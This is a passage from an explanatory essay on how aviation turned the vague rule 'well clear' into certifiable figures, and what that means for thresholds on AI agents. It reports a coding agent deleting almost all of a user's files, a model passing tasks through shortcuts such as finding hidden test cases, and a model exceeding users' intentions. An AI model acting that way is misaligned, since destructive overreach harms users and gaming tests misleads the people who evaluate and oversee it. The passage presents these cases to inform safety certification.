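# Turning vague safety goals into certifiable numerical thresholds for AI agents

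## Vague safety goals, numerical thresholds and certification

Under United States aviation law, a pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear" (eCFR, *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*). The rules set out in detail who gives way, but they give no distance, height or time for "well clear". For example, a balloon has priority over every other category of aircraft, a glider has priority over powered aircraft, and when two similar aircraft converge, the one on the other's right goes first. The later rule for small drones, in the eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, also uses the phrase without a number.

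Many safety rules state a goal in ordinary words and rely on a person on the spot to interpret it. This becomes difficult when a machine has to meet the goal and somebody has to certify (formally confirm) that it does. Engineers, regulators and manufacturers spent years turning "well clear" into figures for drones. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) face a similar problem with goals at least as vague.

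### Why "well clear" needed a number

Hardy, Jack and Hoffler write in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* that, with a pilot aboard, the meaning of "well clear" depends on that pilot's ability, judgment and preferences. This flexibility is useful because any single distance would be too strict in some situations and too lax in others. Two gliders circling slowly in the same rising air can safely fly much closer together than two fast aircraft meeting head-on, and a pilot can also allow for haze or for what the other aircraft seems about to do.

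Cone, Thipphavong and colleagues point out in *UAS Well Clear Recovery against Non-Cooperative Intruders using Vertical Maneuvers* that a drone has nobody aboard to judge whether it is "well clear" of other aircraft. Its software can only compare a measurement with a limit. The people who build its sensors need the limit too, because it determines the range at which the radar must detect other aircraft. Hardy and colleagues simulated drones turning away from oncoming aircraft under six definitions of "well clear". Under the one that a US standards committee had agreed (based on 450 feet vertically, 4,000 feet horizontally and 35 seconds to closest approach), a drone had to begin its turn at least 3.38 nautical miles away, even at its most favourable speed. Under the loosest definition, 1.52 nautical miles was enough, so the choice of definition can more than double the radar range a drone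 needs.

The numerical definition did not replace the legal phrase. Cone and colleagues distinguish the two and call the version in the regulations "subjective". Carreño, Moscato and colleagues tried to make the rest of the rule unambiguous as well by mathematically defining which aircraft has the right of way.

There is also a case for keeping the law vague. An advisory committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended in the *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (FAA, 2022) that "adequate separation" replace "well clear" in the rule. The committee wanted to leave "solution space" for different distances in different situations, and it considered the existing definitions neither safe nor feasible below 500 feet. Under the vaguer wording, it wanted the FAA to set an acceptable level of collision risk and industry standards to supply the technical detail, rather than a return to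 relying on a pilot's judgment. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Part 108, the FAA's new rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

### A comparable goal for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, using websites or sending messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as usually consisting of a general-purpose AI model, tools (such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer) and the code that connects them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, counts a system as an agent only if it can choose its own tools and can both read and change things on a computer.

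Most of this activity is programming. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 publicly listed tools for agents and found that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. In an ordinary job in late 2026, a programmer tells a coding agent that an app keeps running out of memory. The agent reads the program's files, finds the faulty function, rewrites it, runs the tests and reports what it changed. It decides which files to open and which commands to run, mostly without asking. Other tools let agents send emails or move money.

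A natural safety goal for such a system is "do not take harmful actions the user did not authorise". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets nearly the same goal. The model must stay within a scope of autonomy shared with the user, keep side effects small and minimise "bad surprises", meaning lasting damage from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. In one of its examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

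Nearly every word of the goal calls for judgment. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. He acknowledged switching on full-access mode, which lets the system run directly on the computer. In one sense this authorised the command, but not in the sense that matters to most people. A human referee would have little trouble judging this case, but an automated test that scores thousands of jobs needs a rule for it beforehand.

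OpenAI's *Model Spec* suggests recording each scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. In one example, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 before booking a business trip to London. Software can check a booking against that budget, but the budget limits only a single job. A certifier must also decide how often an agent may break such limits before it is unfit for release, which the budget does not specify.

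### The five parts of a certifiable threshold

A threshold is a stated value of a measured quantity at which a decision changes, for example from "may deploy" to "may not deploy". Certifying anything against a threshold requires five things, which the table lists for a drone and for an AI agent. The agent's entries are invented for illustration.

| Part | Drone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | How often the drone fails to stay well clear | Share of jobs in which the agent deletes data without permission |
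| Value | A maximum for that frequency | At most 1 job in 10,000 |
| Situations tested | Encounters across a stated range of speeds, heights and angles | A fixed sample of real coding jobs, some with misleading instructions |
| Accepted method of proof | Simulation and flight tests under a published standard | Comparison of all files before and after each job, under published scoring rules |
| Body that decides | The FAA | A regulator or outside evaluator with the power to refuse release |

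A failure rate needs a stated unit. A rate of 0.1% per job means that one job in a thousand goes wrong. If the rate is per action instead, and a job takes 200 actions that fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a job is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The drone figures of 450 feet, 4,000 feet and 35 seconds define the event to count, a loss of well clear. A separate number is needed for how many of these events are tolerable.

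Pass marks are much less common in AI than measurements. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% with the new model. It noted the 40% relative increase, pointed to the low absolute rate, and concluded that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". The report gives no figure for the bar alongside those rates, so a reader can't tell what result would have failed.

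What a threshold means depends on the situations used to test it. OpenAI measured disallowed content in two ways for that release. One test used difficult conversations based on cases that earlier models had handled badly, and the company warned that its error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. The other re-ran a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the new model. A 1% limit, for example, could be very hard to meet on the first test but so easy on the second that passing would mean little. In aviation, the original standard for drones covered aircraft flying between 40 and 200 knots that could turn at 3 degrees per second or faster. Passing under those conditions is weak evidence about a slower drone, because slow aircraft have trouble getting out of the way in time.

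METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol often reached correct answers through shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, instead of solving the problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the model scored 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Under a 100-hour limit, the model would have been above or below the threshold depending on how METR scored the shortcuts.

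A company that writes its own risk limit, runs its own test and judges the result can revise any of the three when a launch is near. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for fixing limits in advance, partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. In US aviation, *14 C.F.R. § 23.2010* requires a manufacturer of small aeroplanes to show compliance by a method that the head of the FAA has accepted. For some drone rules, the eCFR's *§ 89.415 Rescission* also lets the FAA withdraw its acceptance.

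### Performance, capability and risk thresholds

People use "threshold" for limits on quite different things, and an AI system can satisfy one while failing another.

A performance threshold limits how often or how badly a system may fail in a defined test. A hypothetical example is a limit of one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 jobs. OpenAI already tests whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's own changes. Adding a pass mark and a rule about what happens when a model scores below it would turn this test into a threshold.

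A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as "High" in cybersecurity and added safeguards to match. It did not place the model at the top level, "Critical", because in tests the Sol and Terra versions could find software weaknesses but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

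A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whatever the cause. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

A model below every capability threshold could still carelessly wipe a customer's database, and a perfect record on tests for such mistakes does not show that a model is unable to help an intruder break into a power station's computers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. This finding concerns the model's performance, which its cybersecurity level does not measure.

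People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies use it indirectly. A company first states how much risk is too much, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then estimates the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it for decisions. The estimate is the weakest step, and Koessler and colleagues themselves consider it highly unreliable. The FAA committee similarly warned against confusing the required performance of a drone's collision-avoidance system with the acceptable level of risk, because that system is only one of several layers of protection.

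### Consensus standards, means of compliance and deployment gates

In aviation, the numerical thresholds are usually set outside the law. A consensus standard is a technical document agreed by a committee of companies, agencies and other interested parties. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a rule is met. In guidance for small aeroplanes, the FAA (2017) describes a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that achieves the safety purpose of the regulation, and stresses that it is not the only way to comply. A manufacturer may propose another, with reasons why it serves the same purpose.

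This arrangement comes partly from a 2013 act of Congress, which required the FAA to replace prescriptive rules for small aeroplanes with performance rules, and to use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could meet them. The regulation kept the goal, and much of the detail moved into documents from bodies such as ASTM International and RTCA, whose committee also wrote the drone standard. Acceptance is a separate step, and the regulator can attach conditions. For example, the FAA accepted one ASTM standard for small aeroplanes with a list of changes. A good standard can supply four of the five parts (the quantity, the value, the situations and the method of proof), but not the authority to decide.

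A deployment gate is a rule that blocks release or use until a threshold is met. In the simplest case, the developer takes a measurement and proceeds if the result meets the threshold. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards and measures again. A gate can also open gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax the requirement for human approval as an agent demonstrates reliability, using performance data to decide when. This is a vague goal, like "well clear", until somebody specifies how much reliability is required, on which tasks, and who judges it.

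A threshold with all five parts can still fail. Developers can game it by tuning a system to do well on the test without making it safer in use. It can be incomplete because the measured quantity leaves out a serious harm. The industry it regulates can capture it by shaping the value, the test or the enforcement to serve itself at the public's expense.

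## Numerical safety targets in aviation before drones, and the limits of testing

Aviation regulators set numerical safety targets decades before drones needed them. In the late 1950s the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether to approve a system for landing airliners automatically in bad weather. According to the FAA's *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006), the Board studied nearly twenty landing accidents, mostly of propeller aircraft, and found that airlines had about one accident per million landings. It then asked for a system with a predicted failure rate of at most one in ten million landings, and assumed that any failure would be fatal.

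A figure like this is called a target level of safety, a maximum accident rate that regulators fix in advance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, later compared the British figure with other risks. One of its panels calculated in 1975 that people in the healthiest age groups in Britain died at a rate of six per ten million hours of life. In another study, several countries looked at factories, railways, roads and various kinds of air accident, and suggested a target of between one and six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours, divided among mechanical failures, mid-air collisions and other causes. These comparisons made the British choice look reasonable beside risks that people already lived with, but they don't prove that a particular rate is acceptable.

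### Two ways to justify a separation standard

Many of the distances controllers keep between aircraft were set without a numerical safety target. Controllers using radar traditionally kept aircraft 3 nautical miles apart near an airport and 5 nautical miles apart farther out, because at those distances they could see a clear gap between the two blips on the screen. Thompson (1997), in *Terminal Area Separation Standards*, looked for a documented analysis behind the radar distances and found none. Over the North Atlantic, the airlines' association chose 120 miles between parallel tracks in 1954 because a four-engined propeller airliner flying at right angles to its course would stray that far in half an hour.

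In the 1970s the United Kingdom, the United States and the international pilots' federation discussed reducing the 120-mile separation between aircraft to 90 miles. The absence of collisions at 120 miles was weak evidence about the risk at 90, so they turned to a collision risk model, which Thompson traces to work by Reich in 1966. It uses measured errors in aircraft positions to calculate how often the errors of two aircraft would combine to bring them together. After months of talks the parties agreed on a compromise model, although they knew that many of its assumptions were unproven. Robert Machol, who took part for the pilots, recalled that they wanted something ten times as safe as the overall accident rate. They could not agree on a single number and settled for a range of 0.45 to 1.2 collision accidents per ten million flying hours.

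ICAO now recognises two ways to justify a separation standard. One is to compare the proposed arrangement with a similar one that regulators already accept. The FAA did this when it cut the spacing on final approach from 3 nautical miles to 2.5. It found that most hazards stayed the same, and it required landing aircraft to clear the runway within 50 seconds on average. At first it also required a dry runway, but it dropped this condition after measurements showed that aircraft took about as long to clear a wet one. Comparison needs relatively little data, but it suits only small changes, and the FAA's working group considered the method's results too conservative.

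The alternative is to estimate every relevant risk of the new arrangement and compare the result with a target. Thompson describes how engineers did this for simultaneous landings on parallel runways only 3,400 feet apart. The main danger is a "blunder", in which one aircraft suddenly turns towards the other's path. The target was one fatal accident per 25 million approaches in poor visibility, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. In simulations of the worst case, where an aircraft turns 30 degrees and never corrects its course, the chance of a collision was 4 × 10⁻³.

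Nobody knew how often blunders happened, so the engineers worked backwards from the target to the highest blunder rate that would still meet it. Dividing the target of 4 × 10⁻⁸ by 4 × 10⁻³ gives one worst-case blunder per 100,000 approaches. The engineers guessed that one blunder in a hundred was worst-case, which allows one blunder of any kind per 1,000 approaches. (Thompson prints the target as 4 × 10⁻⁶ at this step, probably because he had already included the factor of a hundred.) Thompson equates this rate with about ten blunders a year at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The design passed because that was far more than anyone believed happened.

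The FAA's working group had doubts about such calculations. Simple probability models had predicted catastrophes that never happened, partly because the models did not account for pilots and controllers catching errors. The group still wanted the calculations, mainly because doing them forces designers to search for ways a system could fail.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known number in aircraft certification applies to the aircraft's own equipment. US and European rules for large aeroplanes (both numbered 25.1309) require any "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators read this as about one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which collects rules and guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, derives the figure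 in four steps:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, which makes 10⁻⁷ per hour. A new design should do no worse.
3. Nobody can check this total until every system on the aircraft has a numerical analysis. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
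4. An equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the reasoning to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The Concorde standard limited the total to 10⁻⁷ and gave no number for a single catastrophic condition. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the British authority divided the total into a hundred equal shares. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, including when it revised the rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The assumption of a hundred conditions still matters, because an aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total five times the original target.

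Less severe failures may happen more often, as the FAA's scale shows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
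| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that a given failure condition ever occurs in that fleet is about 9%. With a hundred conditions all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have nine such accidents on average, which is hard to reconcile with the verbal definition.

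The FAA warns against treating the 10⁻⁹ limit as the whole requirement. In general, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. However, a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The figure excludes crew errors because the FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to them. The FAA also states that the values are not accident-rate goals.

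Manufacturers show that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ target by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures, rather than by testing it for a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. The chance that the first is already present, unnoticed, is 1 in 1,000, and the second occurs once per million hours. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and engineers can check both inputs against ordinary test and service records. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A single fire could burn through two separate cables, so the FAA expects a specific search for common causes.

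### The risk ratio

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. It is the last layer of protection, for cases in which air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. An absolute target was hard to apply to it because, as Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, reports, nobody could give a definitive figure for the risk of collision without it. (ACAS is ICAO's general name for such systems.) The first safety studies, which the American research organisation MITRE completed in the 1980s, estimated a proportion instead:

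risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

If an airspace had ten collisions a year without TCAS, a risk ratio of 0.1 would mean one a year after every aircraft had it. Carpenter cites results from 0.01 to about 0.3.

The ratio of collision rates with and without TCAS is easier to establish than either rate alone. The collision rate per flight hour is the frequency of dangerous encounters multiplied by the chance that such an encounter ends in a collision, and the frequency is hard to measure. If engineers simulate the same encounters with and without TCAS, the frequency cancels out of the ratio. They can also start every simulation with the aircraft already in conflict, so that collisions are common enough to count. Engineers later adopted the ratio for drones for much the same reasons.

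The cancellation works only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. In the late 1980s, simulations based on radar recordings seemed to contradict MITRE's optimistic results, because real encounters differed statistically from those MITRE had assumed. One set produced a ratio of 4.0, which would mean that TCAS quadrupled the risk, although Carpenter attributes this to counting very wide misses as collisions. The designers changed the software to deal with the discrepancy. Carpenter also notes the irony that the most reliable later methods do need the underlying risk, and that their results are very sensitive to it.

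A low ratio can also hide collisions that the system causes. About once a month, for example, two aircraft with TCAS came close to each other because one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. By 1989 an ICAO panel had set limits on the collisions that TCAS failed to prevent and on those it induced, both as proportions and as absolute rates. The panel set these limits aside in 1993, reasoning that they constrained how authorities managed the airspace more than how engineers designed TCAS. Carpenter adds that TCAS had never met them. The United States required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993 anyway. The case for it was that it would reduce collisions, which is a weaker claim than that the remaining risk is acceptable.

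### How much testing a low failure rate needs

The most direct evidence of a low failure rate is a long run of trials without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which the chance of no failures is 5%. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

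To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. For an AI agent limited to one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 jobs, the tester would need about 30,000 jobs without such a deletion. Tests of this size are manageable, but showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Researchers later did the same calculation for driverless cars, in miles. These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the system during testing, so strictly, a software update restarts the count.

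In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Multiplying small failure probabilities works for hardware because two pumps usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistake, so they fail together on the same input.

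Butler and Finelli also examined the obvious ways around the problem. One is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the curve. At very low failure rates, however, the remaining bugs appear so rarely that collecting enough data for the curve would take impossibly long, just as testing the rate directly would. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and have the versions vote on the output. This helps if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence at such low rates also requires an infeasible amount of testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson also found evidence against independence in an experiment published in 1986, in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

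Testers can also draw on how similar systems have performed, which Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered in another 1993 paper. They found that, without strong prior evidence, a system that has run for a given time without failure has only about an even chance of running as long again. Strong prior evidence would improve the odds, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence, so somebody would still have to justify a belief in extreme reliability by means other than the test.

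### Certifying the development process

Aviation regulators responded by certifying how developers produce the software as well as how the finished product performs. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it could be in. It allows manufacturers to instead use "development assurance", a set of planned activities for finding mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous these activities must be.

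For software, developers usually show compliance by following DO-178C, a 2011 consensus standard from RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It assigns software to one of five levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and must account for code that no requirement explains. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys the brakes when the wheels are turning *and* the aircraft is on the ground, testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true, and one in which only the second is true.

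Meeting these objectives does not give the software a failure rate, and engineers cannot derive one from the software's level under DO-178C. A safety assessment can therefore contain careful probabilities for pumps and sensors but none for the program that controls them. Regulators accept Level A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, largely based on experience. This seems reasonable given airliners' safety record, but it is a judgment about the method and its history rather than a measurement of the new program. That judgment also depends heavily on the requirements, since a program that correctly implements a mistaken requirement can meet every objective for the code.

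### Machine-learned components

Machine learning weakens the link between requirements and code. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no lines of code describing a runway. Its behaviour comes from many numbers fitted to example images during training. Running all of its code in a test is easy but proves little, because largely the same arithmetic runs for every image. EASA (2026) acknowledged in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe such a system, and that its behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process.

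By late 2026 EASA had settled on an approach, but its detailed rules were still proposals. In November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. In its framework, EASA asks for evidence that a system works within a declared range of conditions, robustness tests, monitoring in service, and controls on how developers choose and label data. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the proposal covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation. An AI agent that completes whole jobs with little supervision would be closer to EASA's Level 3, "advanced automation". In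 June 2026 EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance.

The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is behind schedule. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. The committee has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft of the main document in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the document in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

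The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with low-risk uses. It separates models that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service, which are harder to certify because they change after approval. The roadmap contains principles and plans but doesn't set thresholds that a system must meet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence in uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

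## Turning "well clear" into a collision probability, 2009 to 2014

Engineers must define which event to count before they can calculate a risk ratio for a drone's avoidance system. For TCAS they counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A drone must also meet the stricter requirement of staying well clear of other aircraft, but in 2009 engineers had no agreed way to tell whether a simulated drone had done so.

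In 2009 an FAA-sponsored workshop considered "sense and avoid" (now usually called "detect and avoid"), the sensors, software and procedures that replace a pilot's eyes in keeping a drone away from other aircraft. The workshop divided the task into self-separation, in which the drone turns early and gently to stay well clear, and collision avoidance, a more abrupt manoeuvre to prevent an imminent collision. It proposed a definition of well clear in words, as being able to stay far enough from other aircraft that no collision-avoidance manoeuvre begins.

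Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, objected that this makes well clear depend on whichever collision-avoidance system is on board. To find the boundary, an engineer would need to know when that system acts and how the pilot responds, and a new system or a software update could move it. The boundary would vary even with TCAS alone, which tells the pilot to climb or descend about 15 seconds before the closest approach at low altitude but about 35 seconds before it above 20,000 feet, according to the NASA slides *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions*.

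A second workshop changed the wording to a distance that would not "normally" cause either aircraft to start such a manoeuvre. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, list two principles that could guide the choice of a distance, though neither gives a figure. The distance should be large enough to avoid setting off TCAS, alarming other pilots or prompting controllers to issue alerts, but small enough that drones don't disrupt traffic by constantly turning away.

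### Asking pilots

Pilots had been applying the rule for decades, so their judgment was one possible source for a figure. Ott (2014) tested 34 pilots in a NASA laboratory for *Well Clear*, a master's thesis at San José State University. Half were commercial or airline pilots and half were general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft. Each pilot watched 64 short scenarios on a traffic display. In each one, an aircraft at the same altitude approached on a collision course from one of eight directions, and the pilot clicked a mouse when it no longer seemed well clear.

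On average, the pilots clicked when an aircraft directly ahead was 35,701 feet away (5.9 nautical miles) and when one directly behind was 15,559 feet away. The aircraft behind was closer but further from a collision in time, at 149 seconds compared with 38, because an aircraft catching up from behind closes the gap slowly. Ott concluded that pilots probably think in seconds about traffic ahead and in distance about traffic behind.

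The pilots disagreed widely. For head-on approaches, the standard deviation in distance was about 20,000 to 27,000 feet, depending on the scenario, more than half the average distance. General aviation pilots left more room on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). When Ott asked which unit came to mind first, 11 pilots answered distance, 12 answered time and 11 answered both. They also split almost evenly on whether drones should keep the same boundary as other aircraft. Even so, 19 of the 34 said they were comfortable with the existing definition, which contained no number.

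The distances are weak evidence for a standard. The pilots were not flying an aircraft and had no outside view, and the display showed them traffic they might not have noticed from a real cockpit until much later. Most of the general aviation pilots had never used such a display, which Ott thought might have made them more cautious. The study still supports a boundary that reaches farther ahead of the aircraft than behind it, although 14 of the pilots drew a circle when Ott asked them to sketch their boundary.

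### Ten million simulated encounters

Three years before Ott's thesis, Weibel and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, had proposed calculating the boundary of well clear from the risk of collision. They reasoned that a pilot turns away when carrying on seems too dangerous. Well clear would then end at the relative position where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. This makes well clear a separation standard, like the distances controllers keep between airliners, and engineers already had methods for such standards.

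The calculation used an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic close approaches between aircraft. Lincoln Laboratory had built it from a year of radar records covering the continental United States. The version in this study represented aircraft whose pilots fly by sight, without a controller directing them. Weibel and colleagues used it to generate ten million pairs of flight paths. They placed one aircraft, representing the drone, at the centre of a cylinder with a radius of 3 nautical miles and a height of 2,000 feet, and started the other on the cylinder's surface. Both followed the paths the model generated, and neither took avoiding action.

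For each position relative to the drone, the researchers counted how many simulated aircraft passed through it and what share of them later had a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the drone. If 200 aircraft pass through a point 1 mile ahead and slightly to the left, and 20 of them later have a near mid-air collision, the risk at that point is 10%. This is the unmitigated risk, the chance of a near mid-air collision if nobody reacts. Joining the points of equal risk gives contours around the drone.

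An aircraft at the same altitude and 4,000 feet directly ahead had about a 10% chance of a near mid-air collision. The contour where that chance fell to 5% extended about 8,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to each side and behind, and the researchers compared its shape to an acorn. It extended only about 200 feet vertically, and they suggested 300 feet to leave a margin. Aircraft at the front of the contour were on average about 45 seconds from their closest approach.

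The calculated boundary and the pilots' boundary have roughly the same shape, but Ott's pilots reacted to aircraft more than four times as far ahead. Part of the gap may come from the artificial conditions of Ott's experiment. Ott also asked pilots to judge only aircraft on a collision course, whereas most of the simulated aircraft 8,000 feet ahead were going to miss.

The researchers used 5% because it was the lowest risk they could compute. Even with ten million pairs, too few aircraft passed through each position to draw a 1% contour in the horizontal plane. They left the decision about what risk is acceptable to later work, which would start from a target level of safety for mid-air collisions and account for every other layer of protection.

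They also named several limits on the results:

- The simulated drone flew like an ordinary aircraft, because the model contained no drones. A slower drone, or one that climbs faster, could meet traffic in different ways.
- The model did not cover aircraft under a controller's direction, so the boundary might not suit them.
- The calculation ignored wake turbulence, which can endanger an aircraft that never comes close to a collision.
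- Real pilots would usually reduce the risk by turning away, though they would sometimes turn into a conflict that did not exist before.

Weibel and colleagues had a good reason to calculate the risk as if nobody reacts before the boundary is reached, since the boundary is supposed to mark the moment when a pilot would begin to react. The missing drones are a more serious problem, because the standard was meant for drones.

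Some aircraft would set off a TCAS alarm before crossing the 5% contour, and preventing this entirely would require a much larger boundary. TCAS reacts when it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 600 feet of each other vertically, so a vertical limit below 600 feet would allow many alarms while the drone was still officially well clear. The researchers added that many of the aircraft in their simulation would not carry TCAS in practice.

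### Combining time and distance

The 8,000-foot and 45-second results describe the same contour, but they are equivalent only at a closing speed of about 105 knots. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover about 22,800 feet in 45 seconds. A boundary based on distance alone therefore gives too little warning of fast traffic unless it is so large that slow traffic constantly violates it.

TCAS designers had met this problem earlier and used time instead. The simplest estimate of the time to closest approach, called tau, is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. Tau is misleading when aircraft are near each other and closing slowly. For example, if one aircraft is half a nautical mile behind another and catching up at 30 knots, tau is a comfortable 60 seconds, but a sudden turn by either aircraft could leave almost no time to react.

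TCAS therefore uses modified tau, which also takes account of slow approaches at short range:

modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* is their closing speed, and *D* is a fixed distance called the distance modification. At long range, *D*² is tiny compared with *r*², so modified tau is almost the same as ordinary tau. As *r* shrinks to *D*, modified tau falls to zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing, and it counts as zero at any shorter distance. With *D* set at 4,000 feet, the two aircraft half a nautical mile apart have a modified tau of zero instead of 60 seconds.

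NASA researchers borrowed this logic for drones in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*. Weibel and colleagues had pointed out a practical advantage of using the same kind of formula as TCAS. If the well-clear time limit is always longer than the TCAS limit, a drone should lose well clear before TCAS sounds an alarm.

Trujillo, Jack and Tsakpinis, in *En Route Detect and Avoid Well Clear in Terminal Area Landing Pattern*, set out the full test in the version that the standards committee later adopted. A loss of well clear occurs when all of these conditions hold at the same moment:

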